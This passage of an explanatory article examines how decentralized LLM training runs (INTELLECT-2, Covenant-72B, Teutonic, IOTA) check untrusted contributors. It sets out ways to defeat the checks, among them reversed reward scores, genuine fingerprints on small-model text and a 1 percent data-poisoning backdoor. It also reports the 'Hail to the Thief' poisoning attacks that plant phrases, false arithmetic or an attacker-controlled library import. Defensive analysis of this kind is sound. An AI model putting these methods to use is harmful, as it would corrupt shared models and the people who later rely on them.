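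According to the launch post, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2*, anyone could join, and four RTX 3090 gaming cards were enough. A contributor installed the company's software, which tested and registered the machine, and then waited for the company's server to send an invitation. The company controlled the training machines, the validators and the servers that distributed the weights.

### How the scores change the model

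The training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares several answers to the same problem. Leaving aside a penalty for length, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. To calculate each answer's advantage, the trainer subtracts the group's average score from the answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation.

If one of four answers to a problem is right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes every token of the right answer more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages. If all four answers score the same, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

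Contributors to this run don't send model updates, so Chloe can't send −126, and an attacker can't multiply an update to carry out the model-replacement attack. The company's machines shortened any gradient longer than 0.1 to keep the training stable, which also limits how far one batch of bad answers can move the model.

Chloe can still cheat through the answers. She could save computation by generating them with a smaller model, stopping early or choosing easy problems. If she wants to do harm, she could report false scores or hide something in the text.

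### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

A validator can't detect that a worker used a smaller model just by rerunning the correct one and comparing the text, because the model's output is partly random and honest workers' machines round differently. In *TOPLOC* (2025), Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues compare the model's internal values instead.

Before a language model chooses a token, its last layer produces a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The list depends on the weights and on all the text so far, so a different model or prompt gives a different list. After every 32 tokens, the contributor's software picks out the 128 largest numbers and their positions. It ignores the small ones because rounding can change them completely.

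To save space, the software sends a formula that passes through all 128 points. With only two points, the formula is a straight line. If position 2 holds 7 and position 5 holds 13, the line 2 × position + 3 passes through both, and the contributor sends the numbers 2 and 3. A validator that recomputes the list puts its own largest positions into the formula. If they are also 2 and 5, it gets 7 and 13, which match its own values. If the fingerprint came from a different model, the validator's largest values will be elsewhere, perhaps at 1 and 4, and the formula gives 5 and 11, which almost certainly won't match its values. The real fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with about 262,000 bytes for the full lists.

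Checking an answer is up to 100 times faster than writing it, according to Jaghouar and colleagues. A contributor produces tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it, while the validator already has the finished answer and can process all of it in one pass. In *VeriLLM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) likewise estimate that checking takes about 1 percent as much computation as writing, but they object that TOPLOC depends on a trusted party to do the checking. In INTELLECT-2, that party was Prime Intellect.

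Results from honest machines differ slightly, so the validator needs a tolerance. Computers store a number as a scale and some digits, as scientists write 32,000 as 3.2 × 10^4. The validator rejects the fingerprint if the two scales differ at more than 38 of the 128 positions. Where the scales match, it compares the digits. The table shows the honest cases with the largest differences and the dishonest cases with the smallest.

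| Comparison | Positions where the scale differed |
|---|---|
| Same model, different processors | at most 20 |
| Same model, different software for one part of the calculation | at most 28 |
| Same model, hidden instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| Same model, hidden instruction to avoid the subject of poverty | at least 74 |
| Different model | at least 125 |

TOPLOC therefore made no mistakes in these tests, and there is a wide gap between 28 and 67. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at the same kind of test data. The hardware tests also covered only about 180,000 fingerprints. If answers in INTELLECT-2 averaged 6,000 tokens, one round would contain about 770,000 fingerprints. An error rate of one in a million would probably not have shown up in the tests, but it could lead validators to flag an honest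 contributor in most rounds if they checked everything.

The tests used answers of 512 tokens, while those in INTELLECT-2 could reach about 32,000. Rounding differences build up as an answer gets longer. Ong and colleagues found the growth moderate, but they measured it only for much shorter texts.

TOPLOC is also weaker at detecting small changes to a model. Ong and colleagues warn that slightly fine-tuned models are much harder to detect, and in reinforcement learning the weights change only slightly from one round to the next. A contributor who skipped the 62-gigabyte download and kept using last round's weights might pass, though this would do little harm, since the run already tolerated answers from older weights. Running the model with 8-bit numbers is more tempting because it saves memory and time. Jaghouar and colleagues say that TOPLOC reliably detects this, but Ong and colleagues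 found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit results, and thought a reliable test might require the contributor and the checker to use identical hardware.

### Who wrote the answer?

A valid fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. Chloe can have a small model write an answer and then pass the text through the large model once, just as the validator does. This gives her a genuine fingerprint for about a hundredth of the work. She could do the same with text she typed herself. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, so INTELLECT-2 added other checks.

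| Check | What the validator tests | Cheating it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | the internal values match the current model | a different or altered model |
| Token sampling | the large model finds the chosen tokens likely | a small model wrote the answer |
| Ending | the answer reached the maximum length, or the model gave its end marker a probability above 0.1 | stopping early |
| Fixed problems | the problems match those assigned to the contributor | picking easy or familiar problems |
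| Score limits | reported numbers lie within a set range | absurd scores |
| File format | the training software can load the file | files that crash the trainer |

The token-sampling check uses the probability that the large model gives to each token in an answer. Most of these probabilities are close to 1 when the large model wrote the answer. When a small model wrote it, a second cluster appears near 0, from tokens the large model would hardly ever choose.

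The check on endings matters because a contributor's work grows with the length of the answer. Someone who stopped a 6,000-token answer after 500 tokens would save more than 90 percent of the work. A formula selects the fixed problems based on the contributor's address, the round and how many files the contributor has already sent, so the validator can repeat the selection. But contributors choose their own addresses, so one could in principle generate many and keep one that leads to convenient problems.

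The scores are the weakest point. Contributors graded their own answers and ran the tests on their own code, and the only check on the scores that Jaghouar and colleagues list is that they fall within the permitted range. Suppose Chloe writes four honest answers, one of them right, but marks the right one wrong and the wrong ones right. The right answer then has an advantage of −1.73 and each wrong one +0.58, when the signs should be reversed. The fingerprints and token probabilities are genuine, so every listed check passes, and the model learns to avoid right answers.

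The operator could close this gap with little effort for maths problems, because it has the correct answers and only needs to compare submissions against them. Coding answers take more work to grade, since the operator would have to run strangers' code in a secure environment.

### When cheating loses money

The validators checked a random part of the submitted files, usually within a minute. If a file failed, the network slashed the contributor's stake and removed the machine. Contributors didn't know which files the validators would check, so cheating on any file risked this penalty.

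Let R be the payment for a file, S the deposit, c the computing cost that cheating saves, and p the probability of an audit. A cheat gains c for certain. With probability p, the cheat is caught and loses both the payment and the deposit, an average loss of p(R + S). Cheating therefore loses money when

p(R + S) > c.

Suppose a worker earns $1 for a file that costs 80 cents of computing to produce honestly, or 10 cents with a small model. Cheating saves the worker 70 cents. The table shows how often the operator has to audit to remove that gain.

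| Deposit | Files the operator must audit |
|---|---|
| none | more than 70% |
| $20 | more than 3.3% |
| $100 | more than 0.7% |
| $1,000 | more than 0.07% |

If an audit detects only some of the cheating, the operator has to audit more. With a 90 percent detection rate, the required audit rate rises from 3.3 to 3.7 percent.

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, suggest using contributors' unpaid earnings as the deposit, so that they don't have to pay one in advance. Their system is a market for running finished models, but the same arithmetic applies here. If the operator holds back each payment for a week, a contributor who completes 2,000 jobs a day has 14,000 payments at stake. Even if cheating saved the full price of a job, and audits caught 90 percent of bad jobs, auditing one job in 12,600 would be enough to make cheating unprofitable. That is about one audit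 every six days, which Lin and Zhang double for safety. A contributor with ten times as many jobs has ten times as much at stake, and so needs only the same number of audits.

New contributors have nothing at stake, so the operator always audits their first job and then gradually audits them less often. With the doubled rate, the operator audits a newcomer who does 2,000 jobs a day about 21 times before the withheld pay reaches its full amount. Anyone who gets caught and returns under a new name has to start again.

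Wrong accusations limit all such schemes. Lin and Zhang show that if honest contributors will accept losing 1 percent of their income to mistakes, the audit may wrongly flag at most 0.9 percent of the honest jobs it checks. A larger deposit doesn't help, because it allows fewer audits but makes each mistake cost an honest contributor proportionally more.

The formula also assumes that cheaters want money. Suppose the operator requires a $20 deposit and audits 5 percent of files, well above the 3.3 percent in the table. An attacker who sends only false files gets an average of 19 accepted before an audit catches one. The attacker earns $19, loses the $20 deposit and spends $2 on computing, for a net loss of $3. That loss deters anyone who wants a profit, but it is a very low price for putting 19 harmful files into a training run. Lin and Zhang also leave outside gains, such as reselling customers'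 prompts, out of their model.

To guard against sabotage, the operator would do better to audit every file, which TOPLOC makes practical. Checking answers takes 1 percent of the computation needed to generate them, so checking every file would add less than 1 percent to the run's total computation. This works only if the audit can detect the sabotage, and a file with a genuine fingerprint but reversed scores would pass every check.

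INTELLECT-2 provides little evidence about how well deposits work. Jaghouar and colleagues don't give the share of files they audited, the size of the deposit or the number of files they rejected. The run used a test version of the company's network, where deposits are normally in tokens without market value. The researchers thank 18 contributors by name or username, and at least one appears to be on the company's own team. A run this small probably attracted few serious attackers.

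The finished model was slightly better than QwQ-32B at maths and coding, so outsiders' answers were good enough to train on. It scored 78.8 on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, compared with 76.6 for QwQ-32B, but did worse on a test of following instructions, with 81.5 compared with 83.4. Jaghouar and colleagues think the gains were small because QwQ-32B had already been through reinforcement learning.

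### Right answers with something added

An attacker can do harm without lying about scores by adding malicious text to a correct answer. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested this on a form of GRPO that has no trusted trainer. Each machine sends its answers to all the others, scores the answers it receives, and trains its own copy of the model.

The attack works because GRPO gives the whole answer a single advantage. The scoring program checks the format and the final result, but not the reasoning in between. If an attacker puts "All hail to the thief" in front of a correct solution, the answer still scores 1, and training makes those words more likely along with the rest. The other machines then begin to produce the phrase.

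The experiments used four machines, one of them malicious, and small Qwen models with 1.5 billion weights. In each round, the machines produced 12 answers to each of 32 problems. In two of the attacks, all four machines answered the same problems, so the attacker supplied three of the 12 answers to each. In the other two, each machine wrote all 12 answers to its own eight problems. The attacks aimed to make the honest models

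- repeat the phrase "Hail to the Thief", which stands in for any text an attacker might want
- calculate that 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 is 5
- import a software library that the attacker controls when they write code
- write needlessly long answers, which makes the model expensive to run.

The software library is probably the most dangerous of these, because the attacker can keep it harmless during training and add malicious code after people start using the model.

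Blagoev and colleagues measured success by how often the honest machines' answers contained the planted content. The model produces it without a trigger, so users would notice it more easily than a backdoor. Nearly all answers contained it after 40 rounds. The table gives the results over 100 rounds, along with two defences.

| Planted behaviour | Result with no defence | Check on each token | Judge model |
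|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase | nearly 100% of answers | stopped it | stopped it |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | about 90% | did not stop it | stopped it after round 50 |
| Attacker's library | over 50% | stopped it | stopped it |
| Long answers | more than twice the length | did not stop it | did not stop it |

To check each token, a machine runs the received answer through its own copy of the model and tests whether every token is among the model's 50 most likely at that point. A maths solution that starts with "All hail to the thief" fails. The false sum "2 + 2 = 5" passes, probably because 5 is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". Long answers pass because the attacker gets them from the model itself, generating 80 answers and submitting the longest correct one.

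The other defence uses a separate language model with 14 billion weights to judge whether an answer is correct and free of malicious content, and sets the score to 0 if it isn't. This judge accepted about 4 percent of the answers with the planted phrase when it reasoned before deciding, and 86 percent when it didn't. With reasoning, it also rejected about a quarter of good, honest solutions. A larger judge with 32 billion weights accepted almost all the honest solutions, but it also accepted 37 percent of those with the phrase, often because it didn't treat the phrase as irrelevant.

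The attackers did not know about either defence or try to get around it. Blagoev and colleagues note that an attacker could add text that tricks the judge into approving an answer. They also suggest a stricter check that would reject every altered answer. If all machines published their random seeds and used software like RepOps, which makes machines round identically, anyone could regenerate an answer and compare it token by token. This would bring the slowdown measured for RepOps, and the checker could no longer save time by processing the text in one pass.

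### Would the attack have worked on INTELLECT-2?

Nobody has tested these attacks on INTELLECT-2, whose setup differs in ways that help both attackers and defenders. Its fixed problems would have made the false sum harder to plant, because the attacker needs problems in which 2 + 2 comes up naturally. Long answers would also have been less effective as an attack, because INTELLECT-2 gave each problem a target length and deducted 0.0003 from the score for every token of difference. An answer 3,000 tokens over the target would lose 0.9, almost all the credit for a correct answer. But the contributor reported that score too, so the trainer would have had to count the tokens itself.

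The planted phrase might well have passed INTELLECT-2's checks. The fingerprint would be genuine, because the attacker can run the altered answer through the real model. The token-sampling check uses the probabilities of all tokens together, so about six unlikely tokens in a 6,000-token answer would hardly change the overall pattern. Testing each token separately, as Blagoev and colleagues did, should be more effective, and the validator already computes most of what this requires.

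The number of contributors an attacker needs depends on how the operator divides the problems. Blagoev and colleagues found that when all machines answer the same problems, a very small share of malicious answers has no effect. When each machine has its own problems, the attack works almost as well with a lower share, because the attacker controls every answer in the group. The attacker then does best by filling half of the group with correct answers that contain the planted content and the other half with gibberish. The gibberish scores 0, which gives the poisoned answers an advantage of +1. If all the answers were correct, every advantage would be 0 and the planted content would have no effect.

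INTELLECT-2 assigned problems by contributor, which suggests that one machine may have written all 16 answers to a problem. Splitting each problem's answers among several contributors would be a simple improvement.

### Other open runs, and what Prime Intellect did next

Gensyn, the company behind Verde, also developed RL Swarm, an open network in which participants train their own models and learn from answers that others share. Its training method, SAPO, lets each machine run a different model. This makes it easier to join but rules out the check on each token, since a machine would need a copy of every other participant's model, though a judge model would still work. The network also has no single shared model to corrupt, so an attacker has to affect each participant's model through the answers it learns from.

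In November 2025, Blagoev and colleagues, two of whom work at Gensyn, wrote that a few decentralized reinforcement-learning systems were running as tests, but that they knew of none that was active and paid participants money. The deposit arithmetic has therefore been tested little in reinforcement learning with real money at stake.

Prime Intellect also asked outsiders to generate text for later use. It released SYNTHETIC-1, with two million worked answers, in February 2025 and announced SYNTHETIC-2, with four million, that July. An operator who collects answers this way has more time to check them than one who needs them for the next training step.

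The company seems to have gone back to ordinary data-centre training for its next large model. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning on a model with 106 billion weights, using up to 512 of Nvidia's H200 processors. The training software is meant to work on anything from one machine to thousands of processors. The paper's summary doesn't mention outside contributors, whom the INTELLECT-2 report had presented as the main novelty, so the company probably trained the model on machines it owned or rented. According to The Information's *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*, the company now competes with other cloud companies that help developers run open models.

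## Covenant-72B: paying anonymous contributors by measured improvement

In INTELLECT-2, outsiders wrote answers and Prime Intellect's own machines did the training. Covenant AI let outsiders do the training and paid them according to how much their updates improved the model. Its scoring system, Gauntlet, runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network of subnets, each of which pays contributors in tokens for a particular task. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2025) describes Gauntlet and its first run, on a subnet called Templar. Contributors needed no approval and did not have to identify themselves.

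Verde and Proof-of-Learning check whether a contributor carried out a prescribed computation, while Gauntlet measures only the result. Lidin and colleagues wanted contributors to find better settings, write faster software or train on extra text, all of which would be rejected by a check that accepts only one exact output.

### How a validator scores an update

The validator scores an update by how much it lowers the loss on random training text. If θ stands for the shared weights, Δ for the pseudo-gradient, D for the text and β for a small step size, the score is

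L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D).

The step has to be small because one contributor's update contains more random error than an average of many. In the one-weight example, Ana's update of 4 with a step of 0.1 moves the weight from 5 to 4.6 and lowers the average loss from 4.83 to 3.71. With a step of 2, the weight would move to −3 and the loss would rise to 12.83, even though Ana's update was honest.

Scores also change a lot between rounds, even for a contributor who does nothing differently. Suppose the validator measures improvements of 0.030 for Ana and 0.020 for Ben in one round, then 0.004 for Ben and 0.002 for Chloe in the next. Ben's score is five times lower in the second round, but the order is still informative, since Ana beat Ben and Ben beat Chloe. Gauntlet therefore feeds only the order into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. Like a chess rating, it estimates each player's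 strength from results against others, so Ana ends up rated above Chloe although the validator never compared them directly. Such indirect comparisons were important in the first run because the validator had time to test only five contributors per round.

In a simulation, a contributor who processed 800,000 tokens per round earned a clearly higher rating than one who processed 400,000. A contributor whose copy of the model was three rounds out of date soon had a lower rating than both.

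### Catching copies and idle machines

Every participant can read the uploaded updates, so Chloe could download Ben's and post it as her own before the round closes. She could also register twice and send the same update under both names. To prevent both, Gauntlet gives each contributor different text to train on in each round. Training on a text usually lowers the loss on that text more than on other text. The validator therefore records +1 if an update lowers the loss more on the assigned text than on other text and −1 if it doesn't, and keeps a running average of these marks.

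If Ana gets +1 in 80 percent of her checks, her average settles near 0.6. Ben's update has no special connection with Chloe's text, so a copy of it gets +1 about half the time and averages 0. Gauntlet multiplies this average by the contributor's rating, so a copier ends up with almost nothing however good the copied update is.

The check records which improvement was larger but not by how much. Chloe might therefore combine Ben's update with a little training of her own to get more +1 marks. She would have to do this within the short upload window, and a slight shift toward +1 would still earn her less than full training. Lidin and colleagues report no test of such blends.

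Validators also run checks that need less compute, which lets them cover more contributors. An update must arrive on time and in the right format. Each contributor also sends two numbers from every table of weights in its copy of the model, and the validator compares them with its own. In the first run, each round moved every weight up or down by one learning rate, so the average difference divided by the learning rate is roughly the number of rounds a contributor is out of step. A contributor fails if this figure is above 3.

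Each failure cuts the running average by a quarter, so eight in a row leave only a tenth of it. The penalty is aimed partly at contributors who work well until they have a high score and then switch off their machines. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, an undated profile of the subnet, describes this as a real problem. The top contributors are always among those checked, so they can't keep a high score for long without working.

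### Who divides the money

To set payments, the validator subtracts the lowest score from everyone's, squares the results and pays in proportion to them. Scores of 4, 3 and 1 become 3, 2 and 0, then 9, 4 and 0, so the three contributors receive 69, 31 and 0 percent. Separately, only updates from the contributors with the G highest scores enter the model, and these are averaged with equal weight.

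Several validators can score the same subnet. Each puts up a stake and risks a penalty for dishonest scoring, and Bittensor combines their scores into one set of payments. But in the first run, only the validator with the largest stake supplied the list of top contributors and the copy of the model that newcomers downloaded. Lidin and colleagues call this a simplification that later versions could remove.

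The scores determine only how a subnet's income is divided. Gaspar explains in *State of Bittensor* that each subnet has its own token, which people buy with TAO, Bittensor's main token. Since November 2025, a subnet's share of newly issued TAO has depended on how much TAO people moved into its token minus how much they took out, averaged over roughly 87 days. If investors take out more TAO than they put in, contributors earn less even with perfect scores.

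### From 1.2 billion weights to 72 billion

The first run lasted 20,000 rounds and averaged the updates of the top 15 contributors in each round. Learn Bittensor's profile lists 84 seconds per round, which makes the run about 19 days long. The standard script processed about 400,000 tokens per contributor per round, but contributors could process more.

Lidin and colleagues compared the result with a model of the same size that they trained conventionally for the same number of rounds. The two scored nearly the same on three tests: 51.0 percent each on HellaSwag, 71.4 against 71.9 on PIQA, and 59.2 against 58.9 on ARC-Easy. The open run also learned faster during the first half, which suggests that payment led people to process extra text. The comparison can't show how efficiently they used it, because the conventional model trained on 120 billion tokens and the open run on somewhere between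 100 and 200 billion.

Covenant-72B used Gauntlet on a model 60 times larger. Contributors trained for 20 minutes per round and spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the 6,190 rounds needed about 91 days. The operator averaged at most 20 updates per round. On average, 24.4 contributors submitted an update each round and the operator included 16.9 of them, leaving out about 30 percent. Lidin and colleagues attribute the exclusions to failed checks and poor updates, but they don't say how many of the excluded contributors were cheating.

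Covenant-72B's developers also counted at least 70 identities over the whole run. They call this a lower limit on the number of participants, since an identity on Bittensor can change hands. But one participant can also hold several identities, so the true number could be lower or higher than 70. Trade press accounts reported the figure as 70 independent people. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* adds that they used ordinary home internet connections and commodity processors, which is hard to reconcile with a minimum of eight B200 GPUs each.

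### The comparison with LLaMA-2-70B

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres. The table also includes K2, another conventionally trained model, and the other tests from the Covenant report. The scores in the first column are from before the last 14 billion tokens of training.

| Test | Covenant-72B, before last phase | Covenant-72B, final | K2, 65 billion weights | LLaMA-2-70B |
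|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.5 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.4 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 81.2 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 82.2 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| HellaSwag | 81.4 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.7 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| Training tokens | 1.09 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |

The final model beats LLaMA-2-70B on two of seven tests, and one of those wins depends on the last training phase. That phase made up about 1.3 percent of the tokens and used a richer mixture, including instructions, code and mathematics. It raised the MMLU score by 4.6 points and hardly changed the other scores.

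The scores are good evidence that strangers exchanging heavily compressed updates over the internet can produce a model close to a conventional one of the same size. They don't fairly compare the two ways of training, because the models differ in data, recipe and number of tokens, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge. The standard is also old, since Clark compared Covenant-72B to a model that would have pleased a user in 2023 or 2024.

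The scores are even weaker evidence of Gauntlet's contribution, because a good final score could equally mean that the system caught every cheat or that few people tried to cheat. Measuring its contribution would require repeating the run without Gauntlet's scoring, or with known attackers among the contributors.

### Does squaring the score stop people from splitting up?

Lidin and colleagues square the scores so that someone with ten processors will run them as one strong contributor instead of ten weak ones. Whether this works depends on how fast the score grows with computing power. Suppose a group of machines with computing power P earns a score proportional to P^a. As one identity, it receives pay proportional to P^(2a). If the owner splits the machines among n identities, each has P/n, and together they receive

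n × (P/n)^(2a) = P^(2a) × n^(1 − 2a).

Staying together pays better only if the last factor is below 1, which requires a to be greater than one half.

| How the score grows | a | Pay of ten identities compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| in proportion to computing power | 1 | 0.1 times |
| somewhat more slowly | 0.75 | 0.32 times |
| with its square root | 0.5 | the same |
| more slowly still | 0.3 | 2.5 times |

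Subtracting the lowest score changes this in the operator's favour. In the square-root case with ten machines, one identity scores 3.16 and ten separate identities score 1 each. If the lowest score on the subnet is 0.5, the single identity is paid 7.1 for every 2.5 paid to the ten together.

Nobody has published a measurement of a, but a rough calculation suggests it may not exceed one half. More text reduces the random error in an update, so it points more accurately in the direction that lowers the loss. If one machine's update has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the ideal direction and the errors are independent, an update from ten machines' pooled text has a similarity of about 0.70. For a small step of fixed length, the improvement in the loss is proportional to this similarity. After the similarities are squared, the pooled update earns 0.50, while ten separate updates earn 10 × 0.09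 = 0.90, or 1.8 times as much.

Gauntlet's actual score depends on ranks, though, so a contributor who is slightly better every time can build up a much higher rating than the size of the advantage suggests. The simulation with 800,000 tokens gives some support for this, but it didn't compare one large contributor with several small ones.

The rule also determines only payment. Because every accepted update has the same weight, someone with ten high-ranking identities has ten times the influence of someone with one very large identity. In Covenant-72B, renting enough hardware for ten identities would have cost about $12,000 a day at Cruz's price of $50 an hour each. An attacker who wanted half of the 20 places might accept lower pay to get them, and the tokens earned would cover part of the rent.

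### One huge update

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in the Gauntlet paper. Some malicious behaviour may never show up in the scores, and a bad update can enter the average before the sender's score falls. Their example of the second gap is a single update large enough to wreck the model.

They expect badly scaled updates to score poorly in many cases. But in their published algorithm, the validator keeps only the sign of each change when it tests an update, so multiplying every number by a million would not change the score.

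According to Learn Bittensor's profile, someone had already disrupted the whole subnet one Christmas Day by sending pseudo-gradients with very large values, and the developers spent 48 hours repairing the damage. The year was probably 2024, since the paper on the first run appeared in 2025. The profile cites no source, neither of the two papers by Lidin and colleagues mentions the attack, and no participant seems to have published a first-hand account. The story is plausible because it matches the weakness the developers describe, but its details are uncertain.

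Both runs rescaled updates before averaging them, so that one very large update could not dominate. The first run divided each update by its own length, so all had length 1. Covenant-72B scaled updates relative to their median length. Suppose 19 honest updates have length 1 and an attacker's has length 1,000,000. A plain average would move the model by about 50,000, almost entirely in the attacker's direction. After scaling, the attacker's update also has length 1 and makes up a twentieth of the average. If the honest updates all agree and the attacker's points in exactly the opposite direction, the model still moves in the honest direction, 90 percent as far as it would without the attacker.

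This stops the Christmas attack as Learn Bittensor describes it, even if the scores react too late. It does little against an attacker who holds many places, or one who sends an ordinary-looking update every round.

### Why a backdoor might pass

In a Covenant round, each contributor trained on 5,760 passages of text. Suppose Chloe trains honestly on 5,702 of them and replaces the remaining 1 percent with passages that link an invented phrase to a behaviour she wants the model to learn. Most of her update would lower the loss on random text and on her assigned text, as an honest one does. The validator's test text wouldn't contain the phrase, and her update would have a normal length.

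Lidin and colleagues did not test a backdoor in either run, so this is only an argument. Federated learning experiments give it some support, since attackers who controlled 0.5 to 1 percent of contributors planted backdoors on rare inputs. One place in Covenant-72B made up about 6 percent of the average, and Chloe could hold it for months while being paid. But those experiments used much smaller models, and Covenant's compression sent only 64 of every 4,096 values in each round. Nobody knows how well a backdoor would survive that compression.

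Checks like Verde's would catch Chloe, but Gauntlet can't use them without giving up the freedom it offers contributors. If someone later discovered the trigger, they might be able to test the publicly stored updates to find which contributor's had strengthened it. But contributors upload to storage they own, so an attacker could delete the updates they uploaded, and the test would then work only if someone else had kept copies.

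### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

Sam Dare, who founded Covenant AI, and Jacob Steeves, who co-founded Bittensor, helped write the Gauntlet paper. They presented Covenant-72B together in March 2026, as TAO Daily's *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI’s TGIF* reports ("Const" is Steeves). On April 9, Dare announced that Covenant AI was leaving Bittensor.

Dare complained that one man, Steeves, controlled a network advertised as having no controller. Three people jointly approve Bittensor's software upgrades, and Dare said Steeves dominated them. He called this arrangement "decentralization theatre". According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare accused Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant's subnets, removing the company's power to moderate its own channels, declaring its infrastructure obsolete and selling tokens to put pressure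 on it.

Steeves replied the next day, in posts that The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) summarises. He said he could not suspend payments and had only sold some of his tokens in subnets that weren't running. He said the sales came to less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism, and said he didn't know what the complaint about infrastructure meant. He did not answer the charge that he controlled the upgrades.

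Both men may be partly right about the payments. A subnet's income depends on money flowing into its token, so any large holder can reduce it by selling, without special powers. Sales as small as Steeves described would have had little effect on an 87-day average. Templar was also paying contributors almost nothing at the time, because it was destroying nearly all of their rewards while it ran a new contest after the 72-billion-parameter run, according to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*

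Dare's conduct weakened his case with many people on the network. TAO Daily reports that he sold tokens worth about 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million, within hours of the announcement. Gaspar reports that the prices of Covenant's subnet tokens fell by as much as 40 percent almost immediately. Gaspar also thinks many of the allegations have been dispelled, but he owns a Bittensor data business and declares a financial interest.

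Contributors had no part in the dispute but bore some of its cost. Someone who had rented eight B200s for a month at a total of $50 an hour would have spent $36,000. If they had received tokens of the same value and kept them, a 40 percent fall in the token price would have cost them $14,400. Gauntlet let the operator pay strangers without trusting them, but nothing comparable protected the strangers from the people who controlled the software, the largest stakes or the subnet's tokens. The model remained available after the split because Covenant had already published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use them.

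### Teutonic: whole models compete

Steeves replaced Templar four days later with a contest named Teutonic. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* reports that he said he had written Templar's original mechanism and now thought it too limited because it forced everyone onto the same hardware. Covenant's team had reached a similar view. In TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap*, they said token prices and the cost of B200 GPUs had left contributors little room to improve during the 72-billion-parameter run. Their next contest, for more efficient training code, lasted less than a day before contributors "broke it" and the team had to start again.

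In Teutonic, a contributor downloads the current best model, improves it by any method and submits the whole model. The evaluator runs both models on the same passages, which are chosen after the submission, and calculates how much lower the submitted model's loss is on each passage. It draws 10,000 random samples from these differences, with repeats allowed, and averages each sample. By default, the submitted model wins only if about 99.9 percent of these averages exceed 0.0015, which corresponds to giving the right next token about 0.15 percent more probability.

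At the launch in April, the current winner received all of the subnet's payments. Dendrite Holdings reports that the main contest ran for 70 days from June 2 and that challengers won 203 of its 2,163 duels. With a 0.1 percent chance of a lucky win per duel, luck should account for no more than about two of those wins.

These rules remove several of Gauntlet's problems. An exact copy can't win because it isn't an improvement, and an idle machine earns nothing. Splitting computing power among several identities brings no advantage because only the best model counts. Crude sabotage also fails because a damaged model loses its duel.

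A backdoor, however, is easier to plant in Teutonic. In Covenant-72B, one attacker could supply about a twentieth of each average. In Teutonic, the winning model replaces the old one, so an attacker who wins sets every weight and doesn't need to multiply an update the way a model-replacement attack does. The duel tests only ordinary text. Later winners would train further from the doctored model, which might or might not erase the backdoor. The model's publishers document no safety testing.

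They also do not identify the 12 datasets used in the contest or say whether anyone checked them for benchmark questions. Teutonic's lead over Covenant-72B on MMLU may therefore be partly due to test questions in the training text. The contest rewarded lower loss, not benchmark scores, so contributors had no direct reason to add test questions.

### Why IOTA gave up winner-takes-all

Macrocosmos, the company behind Orion-100B, had already tried a contest between whole models on another Bittensor subnet, where contributors trained models with up to 14 billion weights in 2024. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, give two reasons for abandoning the contest. Every contributor needed enough memory for the entire model, and winner-takes-all rewards encouraged people to hoard better models rather than let rivals build on them. Teutonic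 makes each winner's model the next starting point, but a contributor can still delay submitting an improvement. The computing used for its 1,960 losing challengers also contributed nothing to the model.

IOTA splits one model into pipeline stages and pays each contributor a fixed amount for every training pass it completes. Each payment score expires after a set time. This payment rule is equivalent to replacing the square in the formula above with a power of 1 and setting a to 1, so a contributor neither gains nor loses by splitting its machines.

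To check the work, a validator secretly picks a contributor, repeats part of its training and compares the results by cosine similarity. This requires everyone to follow the same method, so Quinque and colleagues give up the invention of better methods that Gauntlet was designed to encourage.

Contributors also check each other when they average their weights. The system splits a stage's weights into one piece for each pair of contributors, which makes 1,225 pieces for 50 contributors. Both members of a pair average the same piece, and if their results differ, at least one is wrong. If ten of the 50 collude, only 45 pairs, or 3.7 percent, consist of two colluders who could agree on a false result.

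CLASP, a further method that was not part of the first release, sends each piece of training text along a random route through the pipeline and records the final loss. Routes through contributors who spoil the computation have higher losses, which helps identify them. Quinque and colleagues tested it on a simulated network of five stages with five contributors each. Routes with only honest contributors had an average loss of 4.5, and a dishonest contributor raised it by 10 percent, to 4.95. Routes through an honest contributor in another stage average 4.59, because one in five of them also passes through the dishonest one. The method assumes that dishonest contributors in different stages don't cooperate and that nobody can falsify the reported losses.

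| | Gauntlet | Teutonic | IOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contributor submits | a pseudo-gradient each round | a whole model | the work of one pipeline stage |
| Pay depends on | loss improvement, by rank | being the current winner | the number of training passes |
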